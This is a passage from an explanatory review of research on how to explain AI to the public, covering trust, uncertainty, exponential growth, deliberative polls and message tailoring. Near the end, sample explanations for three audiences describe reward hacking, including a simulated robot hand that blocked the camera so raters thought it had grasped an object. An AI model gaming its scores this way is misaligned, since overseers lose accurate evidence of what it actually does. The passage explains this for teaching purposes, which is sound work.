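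People chose the human-like description 51% of the time on both questions. With about 5,000 choices on each, the margin of error is roughly 1.4 points, so a large average effect is very unlikely. The exceptions were recommender systems and personal assistants, where people trusted the human-like version for their own use about 56% of the time. This preference appeared in two rounds of the study that used different kinds of human-like wording for these products, so it probably has more to do with the products than with particular verbs.

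The forced choice limits what the study can show, because many participants commented that they distrusted both products and had picked the less bad one. The study also didn't test whether people understood the products. Human-like language could mislead people about how a system works even if it doesn't make them trust it more.

Giving a technology human features seems to affect trust more than describing it in human terms. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features, and a robot study in which human-likeness was among the strongest predictors of trust. A chatbot's name and friendly manner may therefore affect trust more than the verbs a newspaper uses to describe it.

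### Asking people to explain how something works

People often think they understand a device until someone asks them how it works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday objects such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, write a step-by-step explanation of how some of them worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell after people wrote the explanations. They fell much less, or not at all, for facts such as capital cities and for the plots of films, so being tested doesn't fully explain the drop.

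The same thing happens with explanations of AI. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training explanations of individual decisions by an AI system. Participants rated their understanding of the system lower after answering questions about how it behaved.

This technique makes people more aware of what they don't know, which could help with overconfident opponents and enthusiasts of a technology. For a while it also seemed to change political views. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to explain exactly how policies such as a carbon trading scheme would work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions, whereas listing reasons for their view did not make them more moderate.

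Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated two of the experiments in three preregistered studies with over 1,000 people in total. Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but this time their positions were no less extreme. Asking opponents of AI to explain how a language model works may therefore show them how little they know, but it probably won't change their minds.

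A persuasive talk can instead raise people's confidence. At the Harvard event on extinction from AI that Kestin and Soares studied, the share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little about the subject before, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that the audience gained clarity. But they didn't test what anyone had learned, so some of the extra confidence could be an illusion of explanatory depth. Researchers could easily check this by asking people to write down the argument after the talk and then rate their confidence again.

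### Stating uncertainty

Experts sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear admitting it will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC's news website. They showed people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others read a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

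Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in vague words. A range reduced their trust in the number only slightly and had little effect on their trust in its source. Vague words reduced trust more. If the aim is calibrated trust, a small loss of trust in an uncertain number is appropriate, because readers should trust it less than an exact one.

These results apply less well to the chance that AI causes human extinction. The range around an unemployment figure comes from measuring a sample of people, whereas the range for extinction comes mostly from disagreement among experts. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, usually did no harm, but that reports of disagreement among experts were more likely to reduce trust or belief.

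Communicators can't honestly avoid that problem by giving a single figure, because some AI researchers think the risk of extinction is almost zero and others think it is very large.

### Natural frequencies

Percentages are particularly confusing when one probability depends on another. Suppose students broke the rules by using AI to write 10% of a university's essays. A detector flags 90% of those essays, but also 5% of the honest ones. If it flags an essay, how likely is the student to be innocent? Many people answer 5% or 10%.

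*Natural frequencies* present the same facts as counts of cases. Out of 1,000 essays, students wrote 100 with AI, and the detector flags 90 of them. Of the 900 honest essays, it flags 45. The probability that a flagged student is innocent is therefore

$$\frac{45}{90+45} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) combined results from 35 articles on problems of this kind. About 4% of people found the right answer when the problem used probabilities, and about 24% did when it used natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people got it wrong. Diagrams also helped.

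Stating a risk as a count rather than a percentage can change how people feel about it as well as how well they understand it. Paul Slovic and colleagues (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from hospital. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those told that a similar patient had a 20% chance of doing so. The two statements describe the same risk, but the first probably makes an attack easier to imagine.

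Natural frequencies work for questions about present AI, such as how often a chatbot or detector makes mistakes, but not for the risk of extinction, because there is no group of 100 similar civilisations in which to count the failures. Saying that "5 in 100" worlds would end makes an estimate based on judgment look like a record of past cases.

### Exponential growth

Growth is *exponential* when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. People tend to underestimate where it leads, a mistake called *exponential growth bias*. Suppose that something doubles every six months, as a measure of what AI can do might. Five years contain ten doublings, so it ends up

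$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

times as large as it began. Someone who draws a straight line through the first doubling adds the starting amount every six months, and expects it to be only $1 + 10 = 11$ times as large.

| Time | Doubling every six months | Straight line from the first doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 2 |
| One year | 4 | 3 |
| Two years | 16 | 5 |
| Three years | 64 | 7 |
| Five years | 1,024 | 11 |

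The straight-line projection looks almost right after one year, but after five years it is too low by a factor of 93, and by then there is little time to correct it.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 in a few years and asked what it would be five years later if nothing stopped the growth. The correct answer was about 25,000, and around two-thirds of people gave less than a tenth of that. Trippenbach and colleagues note that later research has found this tendency to underestimate exponential growth even in highly educated people who know about it.

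Different wording can help people understand exponential growth. In an experiment by Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020), most people badly underestimated how many infections a country could avoid by slowing the spread of a disease. They did better when the researchers described growth by its doubling time instead of a daily percentage. When they were asked how much time the country would gain, the median answer was correct. Joris Lammers and colleagues (2020) found that correcting Americans' mistaken belief that COVID-19 cases were growing in a straight line increased their support for social distancing.

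Trippenbach and colleagues argue that exponential growth bias weakens warnings about AI. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI improves ever faster within a few years by helping to build its successors, will feel unrealistic to people who can't picture such growth. That is plausible, but people who underestimate growth should also expect powerful AI to arrive late. Yet in the Bryson Gillette survey, about half of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years, though the wording may have encouraged that answer.

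Overcorrecting is also a risk. A doubling time describes past growth and doesn't show that the growth will continue. A doubled test score also doesn't necessarily mean that AI is twice as useful or dangerous. An explanation that aims at calibrated trust should show the curve and include what it measures and why growth might slow.

### Lessons about AI

People with lower AI literacy tend to be more enthusiastic about AI, so lessons might make people less enthusiastic. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) provides some evidence from adults, 141 of whom took a lesson in which they played a language model during training, while 133 took a different lesson. Afterwards, the first group reported AI literacy 3.8 points higher than the second, or about 0.58 standard deviations. That difference would move someone from the middle of the second group to about its 72nd percentile.

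Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among people who played the language model and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the others. Both lessons covered AI's limitations, which may explain the fall. The first group learned more, but this made almost no further difference to trust. Trust may therefore depend more on what a lesson covers about AI's limitations than on how much people learn about how AI works.

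Many trials rely on people's own ratings of what they know, which is a weak measure given the illusion of explanatory depth. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested interactive simulations about AI. Self-rated literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 among people who used the simulation on language models. But in the test of another topic, it also rose by 0.09 in a comparison group that had no AI tutorial. Some people may feel more knowledgeable when they answer the same questions again.

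Trials in schools often have similar problems. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluated one-off workshops in three government schools using pupils' own reports of their knowledge and confidence. It had 205 responses before the workshops and 163 afterwards. If less interested pupils were more likely to skip the second survey, the average would rise even if nobody had learned anything.

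Watching what pupils do is more informative. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a chatbot in a science task, though it doesn't establish that the change lasted. Pupils may know how to question an explanation and still not do it when a chatbot's answer is fluent and confident, so the study recommends teaching practical habits as well as facts about AI. Of these lessons, the workshop is the closest to training in calibrated trust.

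### Live demonstrations

Watching a demonstration can teach people little, but they learn more if they first predict the result. Catherine Crouch and colleagues (2004) compared ways of presenting physics demonstrations in a Harvard course. Later, 22% of students who had not seen a demonstration could correctly explain the result, compared with 24% of those who had only watched it, 30% of those who had first predicted the result, and 32% of those who had also discussed their prediction with others.

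A presenter could use the same method when showing an audience what an AI system can do. People could write down which of five tasks they think it will fail, then watch it try all five. Their wrong predictions would show whether they expect too much or too little of it.

Evidence on how AI demonstrations affect attitudes is scarce. Zhigang Xu and colleagues (2018) gave 300 students a ride in an automated car and found that they trusted the technology more afterwards. But an uneventful ride gives little evidence of how often such cars crash, so the students may have become more trusting without becoming better judges of the risk. A demonstration that includes typical failures would do more to help people match their trust to the technology's reliability.

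### Citizens questioning experts

A *deliberative poll* gives ordinary people time and help to think about a subject before they answer questions about it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes a process in which researchers first survey a random sample of citizens. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterward, the researchers survey them again.

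*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on such a poll, held in Norway in 2022. Participants discussed whether the government should use AI to decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives figures for 118 participants and 89 people in a control group.

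Participants rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. Support for using AI rose by between 0.85 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the decision. For parole, the average went from slightly opposed to slightly in favour. These effects on support are about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, far larger than those of most short messages about AI.

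Knowledge alone probably didn't produce this result, which Arnesen and colleagues present as experimental evidence that knowledge and support go together. Self-rated knowledge rose by about half a standard deviation. If knowledge mattered as little here as Allum and colleagues found it did for attitudes to science, that gain would explain about a tenth of the change. The control group had no event, so the rest could come from the discussion, from thinking about specific uses instead of "AI", or from coming to trust the experts.

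The participants were also unusually well educated. The researchers selected 24,001 people at random, and fewer than 1% took part. Of those who did, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone selected.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a larger forum, an online weekend on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Test questions were used to measure participants' knowledge, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The second column below gives the average change across five questions, such as what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (state something false as if it were true).

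| Country | Change in correct answers | AI has a positive impact, before | AI has a positive impact, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +3.7 points | 78% | 82% |
| Germany | +11.4 points | 56% | 61% |
| Spain | +9.5 points | 66% | 75% |
| United States | +9.5 points | 50% | 54% |

Participants learned something over the weekend, but less than one might expect given that the briefing materials contained the answers. Afterwards, only half of the Americans knew what a hallucination was. Attitudes improved by 4 to 9 points, but the improvement didn't match the gains in knowledge. Brazilians learned much less than Germans, yet their attitudes improved almost as much.

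Chang and colleagues compared participants with a control group only on the policy proposals, so they can't show that the forum caused the changes in the table. The policy results suggest that people became more selective about what they supported. In the United States, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, relative to the control group. Support for letting chatbots use them if users knew and could delete their history rose by 0.5 points. But only four of nearly 40 proposals showed a statistically significant effect in the United States, and about two would be expected to do so by chance.

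A later forum had a similar outcome. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes discussions among 503 people in the United States and India in November 2025, organised with companies including Meta and Microsoft. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but open to them if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. The announcement doesn't include participants' views from before the discussions.

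More information doesn't always make people more favourable. In the British debate on GM crops, the 77 people who spent two weeks learning about the subject became more doubtful. The difference may have arisen because Norwegians were considering specific uses by their own government, while Britons were considering products from which companies would profit. The briefing materials or experts may also have been biased. An organiser with an interest in the result, such as Meta, therefore needs outsiders to check both, as happened in Stanford's forums.

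Neither the Norwegian nor the Meta results show whether people still held their new views months later. Such follow-up is feasible, since Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues went back to participants in another deliberation experiment a year later, during American midterm elections (*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*).

These events have also mostly dealt with present AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for instance in housing and health care. A Swiss assembly in November 2025 came closer to transformative AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 citizens met for four days and wrote 20 proposals. The organisers recruited them from 734 survey respondents, 63% of whom were very or extremely concerned that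 AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves. It was meant to advise politicians, so it is better evidence of what people ask for after four days of discussion than of whether the discussion changed their minds.

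## Does fitting an explanation to its audience help?

Explanations work better when they fit what people already know. Fitting a message to people's politics, personality or fears usually makes it only slightly more persuasive, and sometimes makes it less persuasive. Researchers have hardly tested how to explain AI to particular groups, such as teenagers or pensioners, so most advice on that is based on judgment.

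*Tailoring* means changing the content, form or source of a message to suit a person or group. People tailor for comprehension when they replace a technical term with a familiar word, and for persuasion when they tell conservatives that AI threatens tradition and liberals that it threatens equality.

### What people already know

Written-out steps help a beginner solve a physics problem, but they can hinder someone who already knows the method. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) named this pattern in *The expertise reversal effect*. A beginner can hold only a few new ideas in mind at once, and guidance saves them from searching for the next step. An expert already knows the steps, and checking the guidance against them takes attention.

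Matching the amount of support to what people already know has a fairly large effect on learning. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants in total. Beginners learned about 0.51 standard deviations more with a lot of support than with little, enough to move a typical beginner from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. People who already knew a lot learned 0.43 standard deviations less with a lot of support, enough to move a typical one from the 50th percentile to about the 33rd.

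These studies were about teaching, which isn't quite the same as writing an article or giving a talk for the public, but the audience's attention is just as limited. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that "expertise" here means knowledge of the subject rather than professional standing. A judge or a surgeon may therefore be a complete beginner on AI.

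Prior knowledge is also a much better basis for tailoring an explanation than a person's supposed "learning style". Learning & the Brain notes that researchers have debunked the idea that some people are visual learners who need visual teaching. An explainer can usually find out what people know by asking a question or two at the start, rather than guessing from their age or job.

It is better to avoid a technical term than to define it, unless readers will need it later. Olivia Bullock, Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2019) gave 650 adults short texts about new technologies such as self-driving cars, with or without jargon. Jargon made the texts harder to process, and people who had more difficulty saw more risk in the technology and supported it less. Shulman and colleagues (2020) found that defining the terms did not solve the problem.

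Tailoring can also make people more likely to read something. *How effective is tailored print communication?*, an older review of health leaflets, found that people were more likely to read and remember tailored leaflets than similar untailored ones.

There is less evidence on which channel to use. In Existential Risk Observatory surveys, videos raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. But the videos featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so the speakers may have mattered more than the format. The surveys also didn't test whether people understood the argument, only what they believed.

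### Values, identity and fears

The largest body of evidence on tailored persuasion comes from health. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), by Seth Noar and colleagues, combined 57 studies of printed materials with 58,454 participants. Tailoring had an average effect on health behaviour of r = 0.074, or about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The size of the effect depended partly on what the tailored materials were compared with.

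An effect of that size can be worthwhile when a leaflet reaches millions of people. But some of the effect may come from more useful advice. A smoker who plans to quit next week needs different information from one who has never considered it. It's harder to see an equivalent for transformative AI, because individuals have few decisions to make about it.

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts, regardless of their age, education or party. The typical change is about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. If Coppock is right, writing a separate argument for each group would help little.

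In one of Coppock's experiments, with an online sample of 860 Americans, some participants read a newspaper article by a Republican senator who proposed a flat tax. The article raised support for the tax by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 points among Democrats on a seven-point scale. The difference between those effects is probably not chance, so the two groups probably didn't move exactly in parallel, but both moved towards the senator's position. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people and found similarly small effects across parties.

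Even if every message moves everyone in the same direction, some messages may work better on some groups. *Microtargeting* uses data about individuals to choose or write messages for them. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested video advertisements about two policies on over 23,000 people, then used the results to choose advertisements for another 5,000. According to MIT News' *Study*, choosing by a single trait, such as political party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement overall, but using more traits added no further benefit.

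This is compatible with Coppock's argument. Suppose one advertisement moves younger people by 3 points and older people by 5, while another moves younger people by 5 and older people by 2. If the groups are equal in size, the better single advertisement gains 4 points on average. Showing each group its best advertisement gains 5 points, or 25% more, even though both advertisements move both groups in the same direction.

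A 70% gain can also be small in absolute terms. If a message moves opinion by 3 points, a 70% gain adds only about 2 more. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller still in another experiment by the same team. Few people who explain AI could test their messages on 23,000 people first, and without such a test they would be guessing which message suits which audience.

### Messages written by language models

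Language models can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost, which makes tailoring much easier to study. Some results favour tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that the model was more persuasive in debates than humans were when it had personal information about its opponent.

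The ideology result compares a matching message with a mismatched one. A campaign's alternative to tailoring is usually one good message for everyone, and tailoring does much less well in that comparison. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues, tailoring some with up to nine facts about each reader. On average, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to somebody else moved opinion by 3.1 points.

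Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages in two preregistered experiments, one on immigration and one on schools. Each had over 1,800 participants, enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate, based on almost 77,000 British adults who talked to language models about politics. Personalisation made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no version of it added more than 1 point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Improving an explanation's evidence is therefore probably a better use of time than personalising it, but the evidence needs careful checking,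 because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) had mixed results. They gave Americans a ten-cent bonus to keep or donate to cancer charities. Appeals matched to people's age, gender, politics and religiosity did better in one experiment, while mismatched appeals did worse in the other.

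Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on the budget for a fictional flood barrier, with advice from an AI assistant. For some, the assistant explained its arguments with terms and analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. This made it less persuasive than a plain assistant, as did a warm tone with praise and emojis. Using both together was more persuasive than either alone, but no more persuasive than the plain version. Perhaps people find it clumsy when a chatbot tells them it will explain flood defences in terms of their hobby.

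These results don't rule out that better tailoring would help. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) expect other methods and stronger models to show some advantage from tailoring. Their critics think tailoring to personality and moral values would work better than tailoring to demographics. But badly matched messages did worst in several of these experiments, and a generic message avoids that risk.

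### Do age and education change the response?

The evidence for the best-known differences between groups in studies of AI messages is weak. The Existential Risk Observatory found that people with a bachelor's degree raised their estimates of extinction risk by 3.0 points more than people with other levels of education, and that women raised theirs by 4.3 points more than men. Its surveys had no comparison group, and participants saw different articles and videos. The finding about women is statistically stronger, but neither finding is reliable enough to justify separate campaigns.

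Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 and over than on younger people. These were AI-written messages about politics, not messages about AI. The researchers also checked five other characteristics, including education, and found no difference. If tailoring worked equally well on everyone, and each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among six independent checks would be

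$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%.$$

The age difference may be real, but it needs confirming.

Even large experiments are bad at detecting differences in how groups respond, because comparing the effects in two halves of a sample, such as young and old, doubles the margin of error. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic speech about jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points. The margin for a difference between young and old would be about 5 points. If the speech moved young people by 8 points and older people by 5, the experiment would probably miss that 3-point difference.

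Other evidence suggests that groups respond fairly similarly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the least compelling of their six themes in every demographic group. At the Harvard event on extinction, Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between people who worked or studied in academia and everyone else, but a clear difference by familiarity with the subject. Of the people who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate of the risk, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. Ten people are too few to say much about experts, but the overall pattern is another reason to ask about people's knowledge before their age.

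### Who should deliver the message?

People say they trust some sources on AI much more than others. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2023) surveyed over 17,000 people in 17 countries and found that they had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and the armed forces to develop and govern AI in the public interest, and the least in governments and commercial organisations. The Existential Risk Observatory found that people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

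A trusted messenger doesn't necessarily persuade better. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, for example, scientists and journalists were about equally persuasive. But outside a survey, people can ignore sources they distrust, so a trusted messenger may matter most for getting people to listen.

Political messengers are riskier. Coppock treats *group cues*, or information about which groups support a position, as an exception to the rule that people move in parallel. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican support usually rises and Democratic support falls. In experiments that included messages about booster vaccinations, Baxter-King et al. (2025) found that endorsements divided the parties, put people off in general or had no effect. When information had an effect, it moved both parties by similar amounts. As attitudes to AI become more partisan, a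 warning from a famous politician could put off as many people as it persuades.

Ordinary people can also change minds. In a study described by Northwestern University (2025), members of the public tried to persuade people who disagreed with them, and about 30% of attempts succeeded. Around 11% appeared to push people the other way, but the researchers could not distinguish this from measurement error.

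AI company executives have expertise but also an obvious interest in what the public believes. Elaine Walster and colleagues (1966) found that a convicted criminal could be persuasive when arguing for stronger courts, because this went against his own interests. An executive who warns about AI might similarly gain credibility, unless people suspect that the warning is meant to advertise how powerful the product is. For most audiences, a sensible choice of speaker is someone who knows the subject, has little to gain, and will stay to answer questions. No experiment on AI has compared such a speaker with others.

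### Audience by audience

Children may believe that an AI system has a mind. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children and teenagers, aged 9, 12 and 15, spend time with a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. Most thought the robot was intelligent and had feelings, though the 15-year-olds were less likely to think so than the younger children. It seems wise to tell children plainly that a chatbot can sound upset or friendly without being a person, but the study did not test this advice. It measured what children believed, not which explanations correct mistaken beliefs, and it used a physical robot rather than a text chatbot.

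School pupils and university students often want to know what AI means for their careers. An explanation can be more useful to them if they connect it to their own lives. Chris Hulleman and Judith Harackiewicz (2009) asked pupils in science classes to write about how the material was relevant to them. This increased interest and improved grades among those who expected to do badly. Elizabeth Canning and Harackiewicz (2015) later found that simply telling less confident students why something was useful could do harm.

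A teacher could ask students to list the tasks in a job they want and discuss which ones AI can already do. Nobody has tested this approach with AI and careers. The teacher should also admit that nobody knows which jobs will be safe in ten years, since students may choose a degree based on the discussion.

Older adults are more often unsure about AI than younger people, and have heard less about it. Many who never use a chatbot still come across AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 38% of Americans aged 65 and over read AI summaries in search results, and another 14% aren't sure whether they do. For older adults who have never used a chatbot, a search summary is therefore a better starting point for explaining AI.

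In an experiment by Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden (1999), older adults followed spoken instructions better when the speaker added detail and avoided complicated clauses. Shorter sentences, slower speech and a higher pitch didn't help. The advice about how to speak comes from experiments on topics other than AI, while the advice to start with search summaries is based on judgment.

Adults with little schooling are likely to benefit from plain words and from counts instead of percentages, though the experiments on these techniques were not about AI. There is no good evidence that these adults need different arguments. An explainer can check understanding as some doctors do, by asking people to repeat the point in their own words. It also seems sensible to begin with decisions people face, such as whether to trust a message that may have come from AI. Adults with little schooling may know far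 more than the explainer about the work that AI is expected to replace.

Graduates in other fields are harder to judge because they may be comfortable with graphs and long arguments while knowing nothing about how AI works. An economist, for example, may need an explanation of how AI is trained but not of probability. Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggests that using examples from people's professions won't make an argument more persuasive, but it didn't test whether people understood the argument better. A lawyer will also quickly notice when a legal analogy is wrong.

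The most direct evidence on AI researchers is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented them with arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Several months later, about half of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates had no comparison group, and researchers who remembered a friendly conversation may have overstated its influence.

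Gates and Collin Burns then asked around 30 machine-learning researchers to read and rate several writings on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to more philosophical ones. Their favourite was *More Is Different for AI* by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, which argues that larger AI systems can behave in new ways that are hard to predict from smaller ones. The study was small and measured what researchers liked rather than what changed their minds. Researchers have also seen far more capable AI since then.

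The results do fit what we know about expertise. A machine-learning researcher doesn't need to be told what a neural network is, and may stop reading if the text explains it. But most of the experts Field surveyed were barely familiar with instrumental convergence, and they may need as much help with it as anyone else.

### One claim, three explanations

One claim about AI is that a system may learn to get high scores instead of doing its task. In much of AI training, a person or program grades what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a trick also gets a high score, the system may learn the trick. Here is how someone might explain this to three people.

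For a 14-year-old:

> In some games you can score points without doing what the game is supposed to be about. AI can learn to do that too. People train some AI systems by giving them scores, and the systems learn to do more of whatever scored well. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to pick things up. People watched video clips and chose the ones where it seemed to do best. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only *looked* as if it was holding the object. It did this because blocking the view scored well, not because it planned to trick anyone. This doesn't always happen, and nobody knows how often it will happen with much more powerful AI. What would you check besides the score?

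For a retired person who doesn't use chatbots:

> You may have read something written by an AI without looking for it, such as the summary that often appears above search results. Companies train these systems partly by scoring their answers. A system can learn to get good scores without doing the job well, much as a repair firm paid for each job it closes may close some without fixing anything. The firm knows it is cheating, but an AI can do this without any intent. In 2017, for example, a simulated robot hand learned to block the camera's view, so the people scoring it thought it had picked something up. This doesn't always happen, and nobody knows how common it will be in much more powerful AI. But it is one reason to check important answers with an expert, such as a pharmacist if the answer is about your medicine.

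For a machine-learning researcher:

> Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise expected measured reward, $\hat{R}$, which can differ from the intended reward, $R$. If the two agree throughout training, a policy that pursues the grader's approval scores as well as one that does the task, and it scores higher wherever they differ. In 2017 a simulated hand trained on human preferences learned to block the camera instead of grasping the object, which didn't require an internal model of the grader. It remains unclear how often much more capable systems will pursue approval for its own sake, and whether they will do so outside training. A useful test is to make $R$ and $\hat{R}$ diverge and record which one the policy follows.

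| What changes | 14-year-old | Retired non-user | Machine-learning researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Points in a game | A search summary | Measured and intended reward |
| Technical terms | None | None | Several, without definitions |
| Likely mistake to prevent | Thinking the hand was being sneaky | Thinking AI must cheat on purpose, like the firm | Thinking the hand had a model of its grader |
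| What to do next | Think of a better check | Check important answers elsewhere | Run a test |

The claim, the reason it can happen, the experiment and the degree of certainty must stay the same for all three readers. Each learns that this *may* happen, that it has happened in a simple case, and that nobody knows how common it will be in more powerful systems. It would be wrong to frighten the teenager by saying that AI "will trick us" while telling the researcher that the problem is a rare nuisance.

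Nobody has tested these texts, but a test would be easy. A tester could ask each reader what a cleaning robot might do if its score depended on how little rubbish a camera could see. A reader who understood the explanation should say that the robot might hide the rubbish or cover the camera. If the researcher can answer and the teenager can't, the simpler version has left out something important.

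### Is it manipulative to tell groups different things?

Many people associate tailoring with Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target political messages at American voters in 2016. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* warns that AI could become a "manipulation machine" that targets each person's weaknesses. One objection is that such messages bypass people's judgment by playing on their fears. Another is that they make public debate harder. If parents hear only about chatbots and children, and workers hear only about jobs, neither group can check what the other has heard, and a campaign can make them contradictory promises.

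Defenders of tailoring reply that good explainers adapt to their listeners. A doctor describes an illness differently to a child and to a colleague without deceiving either. Using the same text for everybody isn't neutral, because a text that suits graduates leaves other people out. On this view, tailoring becomes manipulative when it changes what people believe about the facts, or when it exploits a weakness unrelated to the argument.

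That reply works well when the goal is comprehension but less well when the goal is persuasion, because a selection of true statements can mislead. A campaign mainly meant to prevent human extinction could talk to parents only about children's safety. Every sentence might be accurate, yet parents could join without knowing the campaign's main aim. The campaign could answer this objection by stating that aim in every version of its message, even those mostly about something else.

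A useful test is whether the explainer would be happy for each audience to read what the others received. Immanuel Kant argued similarly in 1795 that a policy is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. The three explanations above should pass this test. Telling investors that AI will replace most workers while telling workers that their jobs are safe would fail it.

Telling people that a message is tailored is not enough to protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) warned people about political advertisements matched to their personality, but the advertisements still had a persuasive advantage. Publishing every version of a message would at least let journalists and opponents compare them.

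People who want to explain AI honestly lose little by following these rules, because in most of the experiments, fitting a message to someone's identity barely made it more persuasive. They can also be open about fitting an explanation to what their audience knows.
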